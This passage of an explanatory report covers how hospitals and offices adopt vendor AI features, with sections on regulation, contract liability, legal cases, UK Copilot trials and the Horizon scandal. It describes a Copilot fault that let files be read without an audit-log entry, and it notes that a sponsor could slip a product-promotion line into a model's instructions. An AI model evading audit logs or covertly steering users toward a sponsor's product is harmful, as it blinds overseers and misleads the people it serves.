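A hospital rarely knows these numbers, but it can often tell which side is larger. Most vendor features have no trial evidence that they prevent injuries, so b is usually small, and h may be large for tools whose errors are hard to see. If users are attentive, a pilot of a few weeks and a review of sampled notes may be enough for an AI scribe. A tool that prepares drug orders warrants a slower rollout.

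Hospitals also have limited capacity to test features. If a hospital like Memorial had 50 features waiting and could run five eight-week pilots at a time, it would need 80 weeks to test them all, and Epic would have added more by then. It would do better to leave most of them off indefinitely and pilot only the few that address a problem its own staff have identified. If it expects a tool to help but isn't sure, it can switch the tool on in a random half of its wards, so that some patients get any benefit immediately and the others provide a comparison.

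## Regulation, contracts and liability

Hospitals that pilot and monitor AI features mostly do so by choice. American law requires little testing of the decision support built into an electronic health record, and in 2026 two federal agencies relaxed the rules further. When a patient is injured because of a feature, a court may decide who owes compensation, but an existing contract between the hospital and the vendor can determine which of them ultimately pays.

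### When decision support counts as a medical device

Software that helps diagnose or treat disease can be a medical device, and makers of riskier devices must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence before selling them. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support from the definition of a device. To qualify, software has to pass four tests:

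1. Signals: it does not analyse medical images, or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. Information: it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's chart or a treatment guideline.
3. Recommendations: it supports or advises health professionals on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. Review: it lets the professional examine the basis for its advice independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

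The kidney warning for gentamicin passes all of these tests, as long as it shows the doctor the creatinine result and the rule that triggered the warning. Software that looks for tumours on a scan fails the signals test. A chatbot that advises patients fails the recommendations test because its users are not professionals.

The FDA used to read the recommendations test narrowly. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software could list treatment options without counting as a medical device, but it could not recommend just one. A tool that named three antibiotics could therefore avoid regulation, but one that named only the best could not, even if doctors nearly always picked the first on the list.

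The FDA relaxed this position in its January 2026 guidance. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the tool passes the other tests. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate". If a patient has a severe penicillin allergy, cancelling a penicillin order is probably the only appropriate choice. But several antibiotics might suit a patient with an infected kidney, and a vendor whose tool names only one would have to decide for itself whether the policy covers the tool.

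Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the FDA did not change its interpretation of the statute. A tool that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device, and the agency has only said that it will not enforce device requirements for such tools. The FDA could reverse that policy without Congress, so a hospital that depends on one of these tools should ask what the vendor would do in that case.

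The guidance also dropped "time-critical decision making" as a reason for software to fail the recommendations test, according to the National Law Review. Some urgent warnings may still be regulated. In one of the FDA's examples, summarised in Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can stay outside device regulation, but it would be regulated as a device if it predicted imminent events. A score that warns of sepsis in the next few hours looks more like the second kind.

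The review test may be the hardest for newer tools to pass in substance. A doctor can check a creatinine result in seconds, but can't retrace how hundreds of small decision trees, or a language model, turned a whole chart into one piece of advice. Doctors in experiments also missed many planted errors, so the chance to review advice is weak evidence that they will review it properly. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the FDA's changes as incremental. For hospitals, the main effect is that more tools can reach the wards without any federal reviewer seeing evidence that they work.

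### The model card rule

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), had for a time required vendors to disclose some of that evidence. ONC's certification of record software is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of them had it in 2021.

In January 2024 ONC published a rule on predictive decision support, which it defined as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024) concluded that the definition would probably cover language models that a certified vendor supplied to support decisions. From January 2025, certified record systems had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool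 the vendor supplied, in a type of structured disclosure known as a model card.

Akin Gump's *ONC Steps into AI Regulation* notes that ONC had proposed only 14 facts for these tools and that the duty applied regardless of a tool's risk. The table gives examples of what a hospital considering a sepsis score might have learned.

| Part of the card | What it might tell a buyer |
|---|---|
| Developer and funding | Whether a company that sells a sepsis treatment paid for the model |
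| Intended and excluded uses | That the vendor designed the score for adults on wards and not for children |
| Training and test data | Which hospitals supplied the data, and how the vendor defined sepsis |
| Performance and fairness | How accurate the score was, and whether accuracy differed between groups |
| Upkeep | How often the vendor would check and update the model |

Vendors also had to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools. Ropes & Gray's *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI* (2023) reports that they had to keep both the facts and their risk practices up to date. Epic, Amazon and Google had opposed the draft rule, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon*.

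A model card can help a hospital decide what to test, but the hospital still has to do the testing. A card would not have settled whether Epic's first sepsis model worked, because the accuracy figures Epic had already published were much better than those Michigan found. If the card had disclosed that Epic identified sepsis partly from diagnoses and treatment orders, however, a buyer could have asked whether the score merely followed doctors' own suspicions.

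### Why ONC repealed it

In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule dropped only 14, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. ONC kept the basic privacy and security requirements it had proposed to remove, but removed the model card as proposed. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule's publication date is 28 October 2026 and it takes effect on 28 December.

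The change comes from deleting three paragraphs of the decision support criterion. One required records to support the listed facts, another required vendors to let users see and modify those facts, and the last required vendors to manage the risks of predictive tools. The explanation in ONC's proposal also covers simple rule-based alerts, whose cards had to name the developer, the funder and the published evidence for the rule.

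ONC (2025) gave several reasons for that proposal. Vendors had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the cards during care. ONC also said it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at one. It had once estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but now believed those benefits were not appearing. ONC also cited a presidential order to remove barriers to AI, and argued that it was unfair to regulate certified vendors while other technology companies sold similar tools without such duties.

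According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC was arguing by the time of the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government estimates that the rule as a whole will save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. It doesn't follow from that estimate how much the model cards cost.

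The unfairness argument has some merit. A start-up that sold an AI scribe directly to hospitals never had to supply a model card, while Epic did. ONC lacked the power to cover every vendor, but it could have kept the requirement for those that supply most hospitals.

The evidence on use is much weaker. Cards had been available for less than a year when ONC published its proposal, and ONC cited no survey or usage log. Its source for the claim that clinicians lacked interest was a letter from the trade association of record vendors, which had asked for the change. EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule and said the agency had adopted several of the association's recommendations.

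Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and some argued that ONC was considering the wrong readers. The people who buy a tool, approve it or investigate its failures have reason to study a model's training data, while a doctor on a night shift does not. A hospital might read a card carefully once before signing a contract and again after an incident, and counts of bedside use would miss both readings.

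An inquiry into hospitals' algorithms, begun in 2022, supports this view (California Department of Justice, 2026). Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were unbiased and knew little about how the models worked. Some had removed race from their data without checking whether that reduced bias. The inquiry shows that hospitals lacked information, but it started before the cards existed, so it can't show that the cards supplied it.

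California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents called transparency important. People readily say that in surveys, so the use of the coalition's voluntary cards by 36 health systems is more telling, although it could also be used to argue that the law wasn't needed.

ONC's appeal to other regulators leaves a gap. A tool that passes the FDA's four tests is not a device, so the FDA doesn't review it, and ONC no longer requires the vendor to describe it. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum left for many tools inside the record. That rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use patients' race, sex, age or disability. They will now have to ask vendors for the information the card used to contain, and can insist on it only if their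 contract entitles them to it.

### Contract terms that shift the blame

Vendors used contracts to pass responsibility to their customers long before the current AI features. In 2009 Ross Koppel, who had led the study of order entry at the University of Pennsylvania, and the software designer David Kreda described the practice in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and objected to two clauses in particular.

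A "hold harmless" clause stops the customer from making the vendor pay for harm the software causes, and it may also require the customer to cover claims patients bring against the vendor. A "learned intermediary" clause treats the clinician as the expert between the software and the patient, who should therefore catch any mistakes. The idea comes from drug law, where a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor.

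Vendors argued that they do not practise medicine and cannot foresee every patient's circumstances. That defence is reasonable when a doctor misapplies correct information, but much less convincing when the software fails to show it. RT Magazine's *HIT Manufacturers Deserve More Liability for Medical Errors* quotes Koppel's reply that faulty software can create deadly risks "that clinicians cannot foresee". More medical knowledge would not have helped doctors at the Brigham notice the missing thyroid reminders.

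Most contracts also barred hospitals from disclosing faults, even to other customers with the same product. A hospital could discover a dangerous menu and fix it locally while hundreds of others kept using it. Such secrecy also makes it easier to blame the user for what looks like an isolated mistake, as the British Post Office did for years with the people who ran its branches.

According to Penn Medicine, Koppel and Kreda wanted medical associations to oppose blanket clauses protecting vendors from liability, and Congress to recognise vendors' safety responsibilities, as it had with carmakers and seat belts. They did not want vendors to pay for everything. Health Imaging's report on the *JAMA* article says Koppel warned that legal changes should not reduce vendors' incentive to innovate.

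The American Medical Informatics Association declared hold-harmless clauses unethical, according to CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011). Goodman, Berner and colleagues wrote the association's report, *Challenges in ethics, safety, best practices, and oversight regarding HIT vendors*. They included employees of GE Healthcare, Siemens and Cisco, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry.

The secrecy clauses have largely lost their force. Since 2020, federal certification rules have not allowed vendors to stop customers from discussing the usability, security or safety of their software, and ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) does not list that ban among the conditions it changed. No similar ban covers clauses that shift liability. A current contract may cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees and disclaim any promise that a model's output is accurate.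 It may also require the hospital to have a clinician review every draft, which is a new form of the learned intermediary clause.

### eClinicalWorks and Practice Fusion

The largest payments by American record vendors have gone to the government rather than to injured patients. The vendors' customers could claim federal payments tied to certified records. If a vendor obtained its certificate dishonestly, its customers' claims were false even though the customers were innocent. The False Claims Act lets the government recover several times its losses from whoever caused the false claims.

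eClinicalWorks, a Massachusetts company, settled such a case in 2017 for $155 million. To earn certification, its software had to be able to use standard codes for any drug. The Justice Department alleged that the company had instead typed in only the 16 codes that it knew the test would use. The government also alleged that the software sometimes failed to record orders for scans accurately or to check reliably for drug interactions, and that the company had paid customers to promote it. The company did not admit liability.

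A software technician who had worked on the system for New York City brought the case as a whistleblower and received about $30 million. Three founders shared responsibility for nearly all of the settlement, and a developer and two project managers paid smaller sums themselves. The company also agreed to five years of outside monitoring of its software quality. It had to give customers free updates or move their data to a competitor without penalty.

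The problem with the 16 codes could arise in any test with known answers. If a hospital checks a summary tool with the same 200 fictional charts each time, and shares them with the vendor whenever one fails, the tool may improve only on those charts. The hospital should keep some charts private and replace them from time to time.

Practice Fusion gave medical practices its patient record software for free and earned money partly from advertising and drug companies. In 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. It admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker, later identified as Purdue Pharma, in return for putting an alert about pain in the software.

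The alert prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and then offered treatment options that included extended-release opioids. The drug maker paid nearly $1 million for the alert, and its marketing staff helped design it. The alert appeared more than 230 million times between 2016 and the spring of 2019. Prosecutors said that doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The civil settlement also covered 13 other arrangements with drug companies.

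Few of the methods hospitals use to find malfunctions would have caught this. The alert appeared when it was supposed to, and its text looked like ordinary medical advice. A rising acceptance rate would have looked like success. Only someone who knew who paid for the alert, or who compared its options with independent guidelines, had much chance of seeing the problem.

Federal certification rules already listed the funding source among the facts that decision support should disclose. This did not prevent the scheme, because disclosure works only if the vendor is honest and someone takes an interest in what it discloses. A false statement on a required card is much easier to prosecute, but from 28 December vendors will no longer have to state the funding source. A sponsor today would not need a separate alert, since one line in a language model's instructions could make it mention a product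 more often.

State officials can also act against exaggerated claims. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patients' charts for hospitals, over its claim of fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries. The company denied wrongdoing. To support such a claim with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination, so a buyer can reasonably ask how many summaries were reviewed and by whom.

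### One failure and three defendants

Suppose a hospital uses a vendor's tool that summarises charts, and on a Tuesday the vendor switches to a new language model without telling anyone. The summaries now omit diagnoses that appear only in notes from other hospitals. On Thursday a pharmacist reports a missing diagnosis, but nobody reads the ticket. On Saturday a doctor reads a summary that omits a patient's kidney disease and prescribes a full course of gentamicin. The patient has no recent creatinine result, so the kidney warning does not appear. The patient's kidneys fail, and the loss comes to $2 million.

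To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor, and so caused the injury. The patient's lawyer would ask why the doctor didn't open the outside notes or wait for a blood test before giving a drug known to harm kidneys. The doctor would reply that the hospital supplied the summary so that doctors wouldn't have to read those notes. The outcome depends largely on what expert witnesses say other doctors do. If most doctors rely on such summaries, this doctor's reliance looks more reasonable, though a court can still find that a whole profession has been careless.

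A hospital that employs the doctor usually has to pay for the doctor's negligence. The patient can also accuse the hospital itself of negligence in choosing, configuring or monitoring the tool. The unread ticket is the most damaging fact. Even if national guidance on AI is voluntary, a lawyer can present it as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done.

Some American courts compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. By this reasoning, a hospital is negligent if it skips a precaution for which:

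B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. If daily test charts and prompt reading of tickets cost $60,000 a year and lower the yearly chance of a $2 million injury from 6% to 1%, they prevent an expected loss of $100,000 a year (5% × $2 million). Because that is more than they cost, a hospital that skipped them would have trouble defending the decision.

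Hospital lawyers sometimes worry that monitoring can create evidence against the hospital. It can, because a log that shows a fault also shows when the hospital could have known about it. Federal law protects some safety reviews from disclosure in court, but not ordinary records such as support tickets. The safest response is to monitor and act on the findings, because a hospital that didn't monitor would be accused of failing to look for faults.

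A patient may bring a product liability claim against the vendor, arguing that the software was defective. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, partly because it isn't a physical object. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford reviewed more than 800 court cases about software for a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found few decisions on injuries from AI itself. The closest cases involved software that managed care badly, software that doctors consulted, and software inside devices such as surgical robots. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, for example, the plaintiffs alleged that a flawed ordering screen misled doctors about what they had scheduled.

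Mello and Guha explain that patients often struggle to prove a design defect because many states require them to identify a reasonable alternative design. Few patients can do that for a model with billions of parameters. Unusually, this patient can point to the version that ran until Monday, which would have included the kidney disease. The vendor may answer that the new version omits fewer diagnoses overall, and that going back to the old one would have injured other people. The patient's better argument may be failure to warn, since a short notice on Tuesday would have let the hospital run its tests before the weekend.

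Federal law blocks many state lawsuits over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Tools outside device regulation don't have this protection, so a vendor that avoids FDA review may be more exposed to jury trials.

**Causation.** The patient must also show that the injury probably would not have happened without the fault. Suppose 80% of doctors who see kidney disease in a summary choose another drug or a safer dose, and either change would have saved the kidneys of 70% of similar patients. The probability that a correct summary would have prevented the injury is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, which just meets the usual standard of "more likely than not".

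If only 60% of doctors responded to such information, the probability would drop to 42% and the claim would normally fail. A fault that affected 100 patients like this one would have caused about 42 avoidable injuries, but no patient could prove that the fault caused theirs. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome. In other states, it is harder to hold anyone liable for a broken tool if clinicians often ignore it.

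All of this assumes that the hospital can show which version produced the summary and what the summary said. If it stored neither, the patient may be unable to prove the omission happened, and the hospital may be unable to prove the vendor caused it.

An **indemnity** is a promise to cover someone else's loss. Suppose the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the doctor, 30% to the hospital and 50% to the vendor. The hospital employs the doctor, so it is liable for both their shares, or half of the $2 million, before the contract is applied.

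| Contract and claim | Hospital pays | Vendor pays |
|---|---|---|
| No special terms | $1 million | $1 million |
| Patient collects everything from the hospital, which can recover at most $300,000 from the vendor | $1.7 million | $300,000 |
| Hospital has promised to cover patients' claims against the vendor | $2 million | Nothing |

State law affects these results, and insurers would pay much of the money. But under the last contract, the company that changed the model without notice would lose nothing from this claim, so it would have less financial reason to announce the next change. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to consider how likely a tool is to make errors, how likely people are to catch them, and how severe the injuries could be. They also advise hospitals to negotiate hardest for good terms on the riskiest tools.

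### What changes in Europe

The European Union has made it easier to bring a claim against the vendor. Its revised product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It classes software as a product, including AI and software that runs on a supplier's servers, and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects even if they were not careless.

Under these provisions, a manufacturer remains liable for defects introduced by updates under its control, which would include the Tuesday change. A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the vendor refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, was likely. The vendor can't use a contract to avoid liability to the patient, or reduce that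 liability because the hospital was also at fault.

The directive leaves some liability with doctors and hospitals. National law still governs their negligence, and a hospital that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. Hospitals and vendors can agree between themselves who finally bears the cost, so a badly drafted indemnity could leave a European hospital paying too. Member states must write the directive into their own laws. Lawyers will probably argue over when a record system installed in 2020 and updated every few months since becomes a new product.

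European law also requires more before a tool goes on sale. Its device rules have no equivalent of the four American tests, and software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs a certificate from an independent body. The EU's AI Act classes AI in such devices as high-risk. Vendors will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and monitor their products after sale. Hospitals will have to keep logs, report serious incidents and assign trained people to oversee the products.

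The AI Act's original timetable set August 2027 for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028, so a hospital signing a contract now should not count on getting the documentation the Act requires before then. Rules for suppliers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but they do not require anyone to test a chart summary. The Commission has also withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier.

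### Placing responsibility where faults can be found and fixed

Many economists and lawyers argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply, because that party will then have a reason to do it. For hospital software, that party differs from fault to fault. Cerner, but not the hospital, could remove the faulty locations from the Spokane menu. The University of Rochester was better placed than its vendor to judge when its isolation alert should interrupt people.

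The vendor should run the checks that are the same for every customer. Suppose a thorough test of a new language model costs the vendor $200,000, and a reduced version costs each hospital $20,000. If 500 hospitals each ran the reduced version, they would spend $10 million and learn less. Hospitals have to check what differs locally, such as whether the data feed includes outside notes and whether anyone reads the tickets. Clinicians can reasonably be held responsible for what they do with accurate information and for ignoring a plainly visible contradiction.

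The party that detects a fault often can't fix it, so a sensible contract would divide responsibility by time as well as by task. Suppose a vendor changes a clinical decision support tool without telling the hospital. The vendor would be responsible for any resulting injuries until it warned the hospital. Once the hospital had a warning or a credible report from its own staff, it would be responsible for failing to switch the tool off. If the hospital couldn't switch off that one feature, the vendor would be responsible again because it designed the tool that way.

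One objection to basing liability on what each party could have detected is that it rewards hospitals for not monitoring. Courts and contracts can address this by holding a hospital to what one of its size could reasonably have detected. This standard would require less of a rural hospital with 1,000 admissions a year than of Duke, and would leave more of the burden on the rural hospital's vendor. It would also make lawsuits longer, because the parties would argue about what each could have known. Europe's approach is simpler for the patient, who can claim from the manufacturer and leave the companies to settle afterwards which of them was responsible.

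More liability can also make software worse. *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, by Ridgely and Greenberg, examines the malpractice risks of drug-interaction warnings. A supplier that fears being sued over an interaction it left out has a reason to warn about all of them, and a doctor who then dismisses an important warning among fifty others becomes easier to sue than the supplier. A language-model vendor could protect itself the same way by adding "check the full chart" to every summary. Unless courts also treat excessive warnings as a design fault, vendors will keep protecting themselves with warnings that distract users.

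Vendors would also raise prices or release features more slowly. That might not be worthwhile for a tool that drafts routine letters, but the rule is meant to cause some delay for one that prepares drug orders. A company with thousands of hospital customers can also spread the cost of a rare injury much more widely than a single hospital can.

The largest obstacle is hospitals' weak bargaining power. A hospital that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a record system can't credibly threaten to leave over one clause, and the repeal of the model card requirement has given it more to negotiate. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 facts into the purchase contract and requiring them again at every model update. The contract should also guarantee advance notice of changes, a separate off switch for each feature, and prompt warning of faults that other customers have found. It should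 not cap the vendor's liability for injuries caused by unannounced changes.

Hospitals that buy together would have a better chance of getting such terms. Even a strong contract helps only if the customer checks that the vendor is keeping to it. According to Nonalgorithmic, in the first three months of Medicare's pilot of AI for approving treatments in advance, the agency sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The public learned this only because the agency had kept records and a lawsuit forced their release.

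## Vendor AI features in other institutions

Government departments, universities and companies get much of their AI through office software they already use. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, drafts and summarises text inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Excel, and can draw on any work file the user has permission to open. Research on these tools is newer and more limited than the clinical evidence, but the British government has run several large trials.

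### The British government's Copilot trials

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 UK civil servants tried Copilot. According to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*, they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% would not want to go back to working without it. Microsoft called this "a significant productivity boost" worth nearly two weeks per person per year. But nobody timed the civil servants. They reported the 26 minutes themselves, as Werner (2025) makes clear in *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*.

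The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, reports a closer study in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Licence holders used Copilot a little more than once per working day on average. The department asked them to keep a diary for one week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

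The 300 usable diaries described 1,424 tasks. The evaluators subtracted time spent on output nobody used and on tasks people did only because they had Copilot. These corrections removed more than half of the claimed savings. The remaining savings were about two hours per person per week, or 24 minutes a day, very close to the government-wide figure. This agreement is only weak confirmation because both figures depend on people guessing how long a task would have taken otherwise.

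The department therefore also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Saving per task in the diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 48 minutes | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
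| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | none | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 36 minutes | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Both the diaries and the observations showed that Copilot helps with summaries. For data analysis, diarists believed it saved them more than half an hour per task, but observed users were slower and less accurate with it. Slides took eight minutes less with Copilot but contained so many more mistakes that correcting them could easily use up the time saved.

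So few people took part that one unusually slow or careless worker could reverse any of these results, and the department uses them only to supplement the diaries. They still show why a hospital or an office should examine the work as well as ask workers about it. In the diaries, 72% of respondents were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied.

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity. It had collected little data on the question, so the finding doesn't show that productivity stayed the same. Some staff said they spent the saved time on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

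Errors are even harder to judge from these data because respondents, like the doctors who rated AI scribes in Los Angeles, could report only the errors they noticed. Only 22% said they had noticed Copilot presenting false information as fact. Respondents also said that checking an email took less time with Copilot in 51% of cases, which could mean that the drafts were better or that people read them less carefully.

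### What these designs could show

A department cannot tell from any of this what would have happened without Copilot. Volunteers are probably keener than their colleagues, and keen users are more likely to fill in a diary. More than a third of the volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with about a fifth of the randomly chosen staff.

The department had already picked about 300 licence holders at random, so it could have run a randomised trial by picking another 300 people the same way and leaving them without Copilot. It would also have needed a measure to compare between the two groups, such as how many days staff took to answer a letter or how many corrections a manager made to a briefing.

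A longer trial at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began the same month and had more of this structure. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covered 3,549 staff and combined two large surveys with interviews and statistical modelling. Smith's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* reports gains in task efficiency, job satisfaction and "perceived" work quality. Modelling can adjust for differences that the department recorded, such as grade, but it cannot easily adjust for enthusiasm, and staff who think their work has improved may be wrong.

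Office assistants can be tested in randomised trials. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, several of them Microsoft employees, randomly gave Copilot to about half of more than 6,000 workers at dozens of large firms. Software logs showed that people with Copilot spent less time on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. This is stronger evidence of a time saving than any of the government trials. Like many trials of clinical alerts, however, the study measured how people worked and not whether their work was any better.

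### How the features arrive

The British departments chose to try Copilot and decided who got it, but many other users found it in a product they already paid for.

In Australia, Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans and raised the annual price of Personal from A$109 to A$159 and of Family from A$139 to A$179 (Neilson, 2025, *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges*). The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers that they could accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel (ACCC, *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*). Subscribers could also switch to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but they saw this option only once they had started to cancel.

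Microsoft admits that its two emails and its blog post did not mention the Classic plan. According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), by the law firm Maddocks, Microsoft argues that software subscribers expect the product to keep changing, and that Classic was a temporary offer to keep customers who were about to leave. Maddocks thinks these arguments will be hard to sustain. Explaining why Microsoft added Copilot doesn't address the complaint that it described two choices when there were three.

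The court had not ruled when Maddocks wrote in July 2026. Microsoft had already offered affected customers a switch to Classic with a refund, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. The maximum penalty is the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit Microsoft gained. If all 2.7 million subscribers had renewed once at the higher prices, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million extra, so three times the benefit could be much more than A$50 million.

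Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation in July 2026. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the British price of the Personal plan as £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without.

Both cases concern households. Institutions usually have an administrator who can switch features off and someone who has read the contract, but they can't always avoid paying for a feature they don't want. In January 2025 Google added its Gemini assistant to the business plans of Workspace, its office suite, and raised their prices. Administrators could disable Gemini features, but their institutions still had to pay the higher price.

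Free AI features can also cause problems. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) pointed out to the CMA that many Microsoft licences include Copilot Chat, a simpler assistant, at no extra charge. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade had both Copilot Chat and the assistant the department was testing, and confused the two. Some were unsure which rules applied to which, so they used the one being tested less than they could have.

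The CMA is also examining whether Microsoft's institutional customers have a real choice. In October 2026 it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the CMA set special rules for the company. Salvador (2026) reports in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* that these rules could cover how Microsoft bundles products and whether customers can use other AI tools beside or instead of Copilot. Microsoft replies that Copilot already works alongside competing services. The designation would not mean that Microsoft had broken the law. The CMA must make its final decision by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

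### A fault in Copilot's audit log

When Copilot reads a file to answer a question, it should add an entry to the customer's audit log, which shows who opened which document. Institutions use these logs to investigate leaks and, in some industries, to meet legal duties. In July 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed while testing a product that some entries were missing. He found that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file but not to link to it, it gave the summary and the log did not show that anyone had seen the file.

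An employee about to join a competitor could therefore have read confidential documents through Copilot without leaving the usual record. People could also trigger the fault by accident, since some ask for summaries without links for ordinary reasons.

Korman reported the fault on 4 July, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers by 17 August. Microsoft rated the fault "important" but told Korman it would not issue a public vulnerability number or notify customers, because the fix reached them automatically. Customers learned of the fault from Korman's blog post, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. Another security researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the same weakness a year earlier.

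Six weeks is quick compared with the 11 months Cerner took to correct the menu in Spokane, and an automatic fix protects customers who would never have installed it themselves. But the fix can't restore the missing log entries. An institution that investigated a leak from early 2025 and found nothing in the log could have cleared the wrong person, and without a notice it had no reason to look again.

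The fault, like the missing thyroid reminders at the Brigham, went unnoticed because it left nothing for anyone to see. A simple nightly test could have found it. A dummy account would ask Copilot about a known file in several ways, and a script would check that each request appeared in the log. Security teams already run similar checks on other systems.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which contained no AI, is the best-documented British example of an institution blaming users for faults in its supplier's software. Fujitsu's British subsidiary supplied the system, which the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of those branches. If a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated it should, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster.

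Horizon was sometimes wrong. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Scotland tried to record a transfer of £8,000 to a smaller branch. When the screen did not close as expected, the subpostmaster pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu then found more than 100 similar cases going back to 2010.

Subpostmasters' contracts made them responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. The Post Office treated almost any shortfall as proof of one or the other, a reading the High Court rejected in 2019. Helpline staff often told subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems. Fujitsu's staff could see underlying data that subpostmasters couldn't, and could alter branch accounts remotely.

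The courts made matters worse because English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. In England and Wales the Post Office also brought most of the prosecutions itself, so the alleged victim was both investigator and prosecutor.

The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It put the number of people prosecuted and convicted at about 1,000. Williams found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". By then Fujitsu had accepted a moral duty to contribute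 to compensation but had not paid anything.

A system can be right almost all the time and still produce many false accusations, for the same reason that most sepsis alerts are wrong. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 of those accounts. That is about 14 false shortfalls a year. If another 14 subpostmasters steal each year, half of those accused will be innocent.

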